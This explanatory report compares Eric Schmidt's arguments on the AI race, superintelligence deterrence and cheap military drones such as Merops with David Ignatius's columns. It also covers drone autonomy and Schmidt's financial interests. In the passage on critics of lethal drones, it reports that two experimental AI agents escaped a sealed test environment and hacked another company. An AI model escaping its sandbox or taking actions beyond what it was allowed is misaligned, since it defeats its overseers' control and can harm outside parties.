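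The same strategy also calls for competition. It urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, make advanced chips at home and attract foreign AI scientists, much as Schmidt's commission had. The United States would therefore race in almost everything and hold back only from the final bid for dominance. It isn't clear that a government could stop there, because the chips and researchers that help it compete would also help it build superintelligence. The strategy itself warns that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

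*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper weighing alternatives to such a race, treats deterrence as promising because it slows both sides down. But the paper expresses doubt that deterrence could stop progress for good, and warns that it could lead to military escalation. It raises particular concern about AI projects becoming well protected against hacking and other sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left, and the standoff would be much more dangerous than one based on cyberattacks.

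Schmidt may since have become less convinced that the race for superintelligence is the one that matters. A commentary called *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes him as apparently concluding that the American bet on artificial general intelligence was a bad one, only months after he had promoted it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Such a change would ease the conflict, since competing to put ordinary AI to use gives the two countries less reason to sabotage each other. But he still argued in his December 2025 essay, which stressed adoption, that the United States could stay ahead only by competing on all fronts.

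Ignatius reported both sides of Schmidt's thinking in 2022 but never compared them. In September he described the consequences of losing the race, and in November he described the catastrophe to which racing might lead, without referring to the earlier column or to SCSP. He was also less skeptical in November, when he repeated Kissinger's claim about unilateral advantage without comment, than in September, when he questioned how far ahead China really was. He had access to Schmidt both times and could have asked which limits on AI Schmidt would accept if they meant the United States would lose its lead, though a writer can reasonably cover two dangers in two short columns. He does not appear to have written about the 2025 paper, in which Schmidt came closest to answering that question.

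### The AI Expo

On May 7, 2024, Ignatius was the first guest at SCSP's first AI Expo for National Competitiveness, in Washington. About 13,000 people attended the expo. Tammy Haddad, the founder of the Washington AI Network, interviewed him on stage, and they spent much of the time on Gaza, terrorism and the coming US election. In the recording, Washington AI Network's *Ep. 18*, Ignatius said he had followed Schmidt's conference and the studies that preceded it. He said he knew of nobody who was "taking national security technology issues more seriously than Eric is," and he called it an honor to be there.

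This is warmer than anything Ignatius wrote about Schmidt in the 2021 and 2022 columns, but a guest thanking his host is usually generous, so the tone is weak evidence of his views. He praised Schmidt for taking a subject seriously, which someone could do while disagreeing with most of Schmidt's proposals. He did not endorse subsidies, a new White House council or a faster arms program. He came closest to agreeing with Schmidt on policy when he said he hoped the Space Force would attract "the best and the brightest" and added that Schmidt was passionate about bringing such people into government.

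The audience received copies of *Phantom Orbit*, Ignatius's new novel about space weapons, according to Washington AI Network's *Washington Post Columnist David Ignatius Live at the AI Expo* (2024). The organizers do not say who paid for them.

Ignatius was more critical when Haddad asked about private companies in war. He said Ukraine's army could not communicate or coordinate its forces without Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, and he credited entrepreneurs with making launches cheap enough to put 5,000 of the satellites in orbit. But he told Haddad that entrepreneurs who are central to national security "can take their chips and walk away." He found it "all too realistic" that Musk could cut off the signal if he got tired of the war or wanted to protect Tesla's business in China.

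Ignatius was describing what a government risks when it depends on one owner's goodwill. This was a pointed thing to say at an event hosted by an organization that Schmidt, a technology billionaire, had founded and funded, and Schmidt's commission had wanted government and industry to work more closely together. Ignatius did not apply the warning to Schmidt, who would himself supply weapons to Ukraine.

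Ignatius was openly unsure about superintelligence. He had asked people who design the most advanced systems whether AI would keep learning as fast as it had in recent years, and they tended to answer, "I don't know." He thought this was a good reason for events like the Expo, where "the smartest people in private and public roles" could discuss the technology. He did not bring up Kissinger's proposal for talks with China, though officials and defense contractors would have been a good audience for it.

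## Military AI, drones and Schmidt's weapons companies

When Schmidt testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021, he mostly criticized how the Pentagon buys weapons. He told the senators that its problem "is not innovation, but innovation adoption." Companies were already selling much of what the military needed, and he wanted it to buy more. He blamed a budget process from the 1960s, which pays for basic research and finished weapons but leaves little flexible money for the prototypes and experiments in between. He also disliked how the Pentagon separated purchasing from design and treated software as an afterthought. He thought engineers should develop missiles as carmakers now develop cars, by simulating them in software and revising them quickly.

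Schmidt told the senators that Azerbaijan had recently used drones to defeat air defenses and mechanized forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and that he expected American troops to face the same kind of attack soon. But he also said that rushing AI into service would backfire if soldiers lost confidence in it. He asked for an entirely new approach to testing, and warned that autonomous weapons could raise the risk of escalation "if improperly designed or used."

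### Ignatius's drone columns of 2021

Ignatius reached similar conclusions that summer without citing Schmidt. *In Warfare, the Future is Now* (Ignatius, 2021) describes Ignatius watching a small quadcopter fly through the window of an empty warehouse in Virginia, search the building room by room and come out with a map. Shield AI, the start-up that made the drone, had put the software on board so that the drone would keep working when an enemy jammed its radio link. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, co-founded the company after his unit took casualties in Afghanistan because he couldn't tell whether a hostile building had civilians inside. Ignatius also tried virtual-reality goggles from another start-up, Anduril, whose software lets one person operate many unmanned systems.

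Ignatius concluded that such machines could make American troops much safer, at far lower cost than aircraft carriers and fighter jets, and that potential adversaries were fielding them "faster than the Pentagon can keep up." This is consistent with Schmidt's views. But Ignatius added that they make conflict more likely, because attacking becomes easier and less bloody for the attacker. That problem is harder to fix than Schmidt's worry about badly designed weapons, which better testing can make less dangerous, because a weapon that works perfectly makes attacking even easier. Ignatius gave the point one sentence, and ended by calling it encouraging that veterans such as Tseng were building systems to keep troops safe.

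Ignatius disclosed that his wife, a software engineer at BAE Systems, had worked on Squad X, which the column describes. This Pentagon research program gives a Marine squad autonomous air and ground vehicles.

In *The Latest Revolutionary Tools in Warfare?*, an August piece on defending against drones, Ignatius (2021) described a video from the start-up Epirus in which a microwave pulse from a ground station knocks down a swarm of eight drones. Epirus said its system could disable an enemy drone without affecting a friendly one a few feet away. Ignatius again found the Pentagon slow. He noted that China had been developing microwave weapons for more than a decade, and that skeptics wanted to see the Epirus system work on a real battlefield.

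Both columns depend heavily on company demonstrations, and this weakens one passage. Ignatius repeated the chief executive's assurance that the Epirus beam can't harm people because, "unlike other systems," it emits no ionizing radiation. No microwave weapon emits ionizing radiation, but microwaves can injure by heating, so the assurance doesn't settle whether the beam is safe.

Impatience with Pentagon purchasing was common among people who worked on defense, so the overlap with Schmidt is no evidence that Ignatius took the argument from him. Christian Brose, the Anduril executive who showed Ignatius the goggles, had campaigned for military reform for years as a Senate aide.

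### Ukraine changes the argument

Schmidt started visiting Ukraine in 2022, and his essays from there went further than his testimony. He and Will Roper, a former head of Air Force acquisition, wrote in *Time* that modern warfare "now transforms at startup speeds" (Schmidt and Roper, 2023). In *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War* (January 2024), Schmidt reported that Ukraine aimed to acquire more than two million drones that year and that Russia would at least match it. He predicted that with so many drones in the air, any troops or equipment that moved would be easy targets, and each army would concentrate on destroying the other's drones.

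That autumn he told an investment conference in Saudi Arabia that the US Army should give away its tanks and buy drones, according to Telecomlive's *When Google’s former CEO Eric Schmidt, whose company builds drones for Ukraine*. His reasoning was that "a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank," as quoted in *Quote of the day by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

A tank costs a thousand times as much as a drone, so many drones can miss and the attack will still cost less than the tank. But the price difference doesn't show that drones can do a tank's job, which includes taking ground. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the view of the military analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who thinks drones dominate in Ukraine because the front hardly moves, and would not necessarily dominate elsewhere. Schmidt's own reporting gives this some support, since drones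 were one of several things stopping the tanks. In July 2023, his *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine* described a mined zone five kilometers wide with rows of concrete anti-tank obstacles behind it.

By 2026 Schmidt was calling the change the largest revolution in military affairs in history. In Gardels's *AI & Drones*, an interview for the magazine *Noema*, he said that armies should send in robots first, to absorb fire and clear the battlefield, and people last. He had earlier complained that the Pentagon bought new technology too slowly, and he now also thought it was spending much of its money on expensive platforms built on assumptions that the war in Ukraine had already disproved. The interview is most persuasive on air defense, where he compares Russia's goal of building 1,000 Shaheds (long-range attack drones of Iranian design) a day with the 600 Patriot interceptor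 missiles that Lockheed Martin made in a year.

### The companies

By then Schmidt was also selling a cheaper interceptor. *To Fight Iran’s Drones, U.S. Taps Ukraine’s Hard-Earned Knowledge* (Schwirtz, 2026), a *New York Times* report, traces it to the summer of 2023, when Schmidt visited the front and asked a Ukrainian drone unit for advice on producing battle drones. The unit's commander, Sergeant Oleksandr Karpiuk, and others persuaded him to work on stopping Russian drones instead. The result was Merops, which launches small drones to destroy other drones in flight.

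Schmidt's ventures have had several names. The first was White Stork, in 2023, and the usual account is that it became Project Eagle, although neither the Army nor *Noema* documents that change. *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), an Army article, does document the next one, identifying the maker of Merops as Perennial Autonomy, "formerly Project Eagle." *Noema* also links Schmidt to a company called Swift Beat. Xony's *Eric Schmidt on Ukraine*, a weakly sourced profile, says Schmidt's side signed a memorandum on long-term partnership with Ukraine's defense ministry in July 2025.

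Schmidt kept working on attack drones after he took Karpiuk's advice. The Army article lists two other Perennial products, Hornet and Bumblebee. Hornet costs about $5,000 and carries five kilograms of explosives up to 200 kilometers on a one-way trip, according to *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### How Merops works

A Merops crew of four carries its main equipment on a pickup truck or light military vehicle. Radar and electro-optical sensors detect and track an approaching drone (Watkins, 2025, *NATO allies demonstrate counter-UAS capability during live-fire demonstration in Poland*). The crew then fires a Surveyor interceptor from a pneumatic launcher. A pilot on the ground can steer the Surveyor, but it can also fly autonomously, according to Militarnyi's *Merops Counter-Drone System Gains Integration With Various Radars*. Close to the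 target, its own sensors guide it. They can home in on radio signals, radar or heat, so jamming GPS or the control link may not protect the drone. In training, the interceptors land by parachute and crews reuse them.

Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026) reports that the Surveyor carries a two-kilogram fragmentation warhead, flies at up to 280 kilometers an hour and has a range of roughly five to 20 kilometers. At top speed, it needs a little over four minutes to fly 20 kilometers. It can catch a slow, propeller-driven Shahed but not a ballistic missile. Each crew covers a small area, so defending a country takes many crews.

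Ukrainian forces first used Merops in June 2024, according to Army Times. Rozouvan's *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* cites a NATO official whose dates would put it slightly earlier. Officials told Schwirtz that the system had destroyed thousands of Russian attack drones and accounted for about 90 percent of the Shaheds brought down before similar systems arrived. The 90 percent presumably covers only kills by interceptor drones, because Ukraine had been shooting down Shaheds by other means since 2022. Xony repeats the figure without the time limit, which makes it sound like a current share of all interceptions.

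Outsiders can check little of this. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in September 2026 that the manufacturer strictly limits information about Merops. LB.ua's journalists, visiting crews in training, could not photograph the drone up close or show how it takes off, although the US Army had published photographs ten months earlier of soldiers preparing launches in Poland. C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026) describes an unverified clip that the analyst Rob Lee believed was the first public video of Merops attacking a Shahed. The clip appeared two years after the system entered combat. LB.ua's guide, who runs an air-defense project for a Ukrainian charity, had a low opinion of most interceptor makers, some of which had sent him drones that didn't fly properly, but he named Merops as a good example.

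### Price and purchases

After Russian drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in 2025, the US Army bought 50 Merops systems for use there. Within 48 hours of a demonstration, it also arranged to receive about $6 million worth of Merops, Hornet and Bumblebee equipment. The equipment arrived over the next 90 days. American troops began training with Merops in Germany in January 2026.

The much larger purchase came with the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops within about eight days. He told Bloomberg that it sent 10,000 to the Middle East within five days, according to Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt’s drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany*. But two weeks into the war, a defense official told Schwirtz that thousands of interceptors would arrive over the next few weeks. Driscoll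 was probably counting interceptors when they were ordered or dispatched, before they reached the troops.

Officials put the price of a Merops interceptor at about $15,000 and hope to get it below $10,000. Driscoll compared this with $30,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed and said it put the Army "on the right end of the cost curve." Whether it does depends on how often the interceptors hit, because the average cost of a kill is the interceptor's price divided by its success rate. At $15,000 per interceptor, a kill costs less than a $30,000 Shahed only if more than half the interceptors succeed, and less than a $50,000 Shahed only if more than 30 percent do. This calculation leaves out the cost of radars, launchers and crews. Driscoll gave Congress no success rate in the testimony that Army Times reports.

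Merops looks very cheap, though, next to a Patriot missile, which costs about $3 million. An American official told Schwirtz that US forces had fired some 800 Patriots in the first two weeks, or roughly $2.4 billion worth. All 13,000 Merops interceptors would cost about $195 million, the price of 65 Patriots. Many of those Patriots may have been aimed at ballistic missiles, which Merops can't stop, but using Merops instead of a Patriot against a Shahed saves a lot of money. Perennial compares less favorably with Skyfall, a Ukrainian company that sells its P1-Sun interceptors to Ukraine's military for about $1,000 each.

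Perennial continued to win orders, announcing in June 2026 a three-year Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million, according to UAS Magazine's *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*. The government doesn't have to spend the full amount under this type of contract. Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*, reported that Merops took 142 days to become a program of record, meaning a regular part of the Army's plans and budget, and had that status by October. The Army has also opened a competition for its own low-cost interceptor, which should make it less dependent on one entrepreneur, the danger Ignatius had raised about Musk.

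This is close to what Schmidt had asked the senators for in 2021, including buying something already on the market. But his arguments alone didn't bring it about. An American official told Schwirtz that the military had watched Ukraine learn about drones "in blood for four years" and had not taken the lessons seriously enough until Iranian drones started killing Americans.

### Autonomy and profit

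*Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (Australian Financial Review, 2024) starts with the 2018 revolt by Google employees over a $14 million contract to help the Pentagon find potential targets in drone footage, from which the company withdrew. Schmidt's drones go well beyond what those employees opposed. A press report reposted under the title *Ukranian Drones* describes two Ukrainian operators sending a Bumblebee against a building after Russian jammers had stopped earlier attempts. They checked the camera image against a map and agreed on the target, then one of them flipped a switch that released the drone from human control. The drone lost contact on the way down and continued the attack.

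A person chose that target, so the attack arguably meets the standard of Schmidt's old commission, which wanted a human to authorize the use of such weapons. But nobody could have called off the attack if a civilian had walked in. In a 2024 essay quoted by the Washington Examiner, Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the United States must keep military AI "under human command" and make sure it can distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

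Schmidt was less strict when Gardels asked whether machines would take over decisions to kill. He said humans would keep the central role, but "on the loop," supervising and stepping in when something looks wrong, without necessarily approving each shot. He also expects every serious military to let a drone finish the attack on its own when jamming cuts the link. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a supervisor needs a working link as much as a pilot does. In the case Schmidt considers most important, nobody would be on the loop either, and human control would be limited to choosing the target before launch.

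Schmidt's deeper reason is what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint." If one side's drones wait for permission and the other's don't, the cautious side may lose, and he doubts that democracies can accept this for long. He offered the argument as a warning, comparing the situation to the First World War, when one side used poison gas and the other felt it had to do the same. But governments banned the use of gas in war in 1925, and the main armies of the Second World War largely avoided using it on the battlefield, so the comparison also suggests that restraint can return. In the interview, Schmidt proposed no such limit for conventional weapons. The only firm limit he set was that people should keep control of nuclear weapons.

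Critics want stricter limits on lethal drones. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, opens with two experimental OpenAI agents that escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another company. The comparison is loose for a Bumblebee, because a drone following a target that a person has already picked has far less autonomy. It would fit better if armies let software choose the targets. Merops is the least worrying of the three products because it hunts uncrewed machines, though a mistake near a crewed aircraft could still kill people.

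The other criticism concerns Schmidt's financial interests. The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* describes Schmidt, one of many businessmen who had come to Kyiv for the drones, dancing in a club there the day after *Time* published his essay. Critics had already questioned his investments when he was on the commission, but the connection is now much more direct. He publicly argues that Western armies must buy cheap drones in bulk, and his company sells them. He didn't discuss this in the *Noema* interview, though the magazine's introduction mentions his drone ventures. Perennial's spokeswoman declined to comment to Schwirtz.

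Schmidt's best defense is that the product seems to work and that Ukraine wanted it. The Insider adds that cooperation with Perennial and Palantir, an American data company, gives Ukraine's army advanced technology and helps attract investment. That answers the charge that he is merely exploiting a war, but he still isn't a neutral judge of whether the Army should scrap its tanks.

### Ignatius on the drone war

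A search for Ignatius columns on White Stork, Project Eagle, Swift Beat, Perennial or Merops found none. The search did not cover all of his work from 2025 and 2026, so one may exist. This result is not evidence that he approves or disapproves of the companies.

Ignatius (2024) came closest to this subject in an April column from Ukraine, *How Ukraine's Tech Army Is Taking the Fight To Russia*. It described Palantir software that maps a drone's route around Russian jammers and air defenses, and Ignatius disclosed that he had traveled with a team from the company. A Ukrainian official told him that the country had gone from seven drone companies to nearly 300 in 18 months. Ignatius expected the next step to be AI that could get cheap drones to their targets through heavy jamming, an ability Bumblebee's operators later relied on.

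Much of this resembles Schmidt's essays from the same months, especially the emphasis on how fast each side adapts, but Ignatius again didn't cite him. He wrote that Ukraine's supporters in technology included unnamed "prominent American billionaires", which could refer to Schmidt or equally to others. *Post* reporters had named Schmidt as an investor in Ukraine's drone industry nine months earlier, in a story that also ran as *War in Ukraine spurs revolution in drone warfare using AI*.

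Ignatius was enthusiastic about the inventors, whom he compared to the international brigades of the Spanish Civil War, but he was also more worried than in 2021. He wrote that as these systems become autonomous, the danger of escalation and of their spread around the world "is huge," and he quoted campaigners who want new laws on what such weapons may do. He also gave a Ukrainian adviser's reply that autonomous weapons would save lives in a country short of soldiers, and he did not side with either the campaigners or the adviser.
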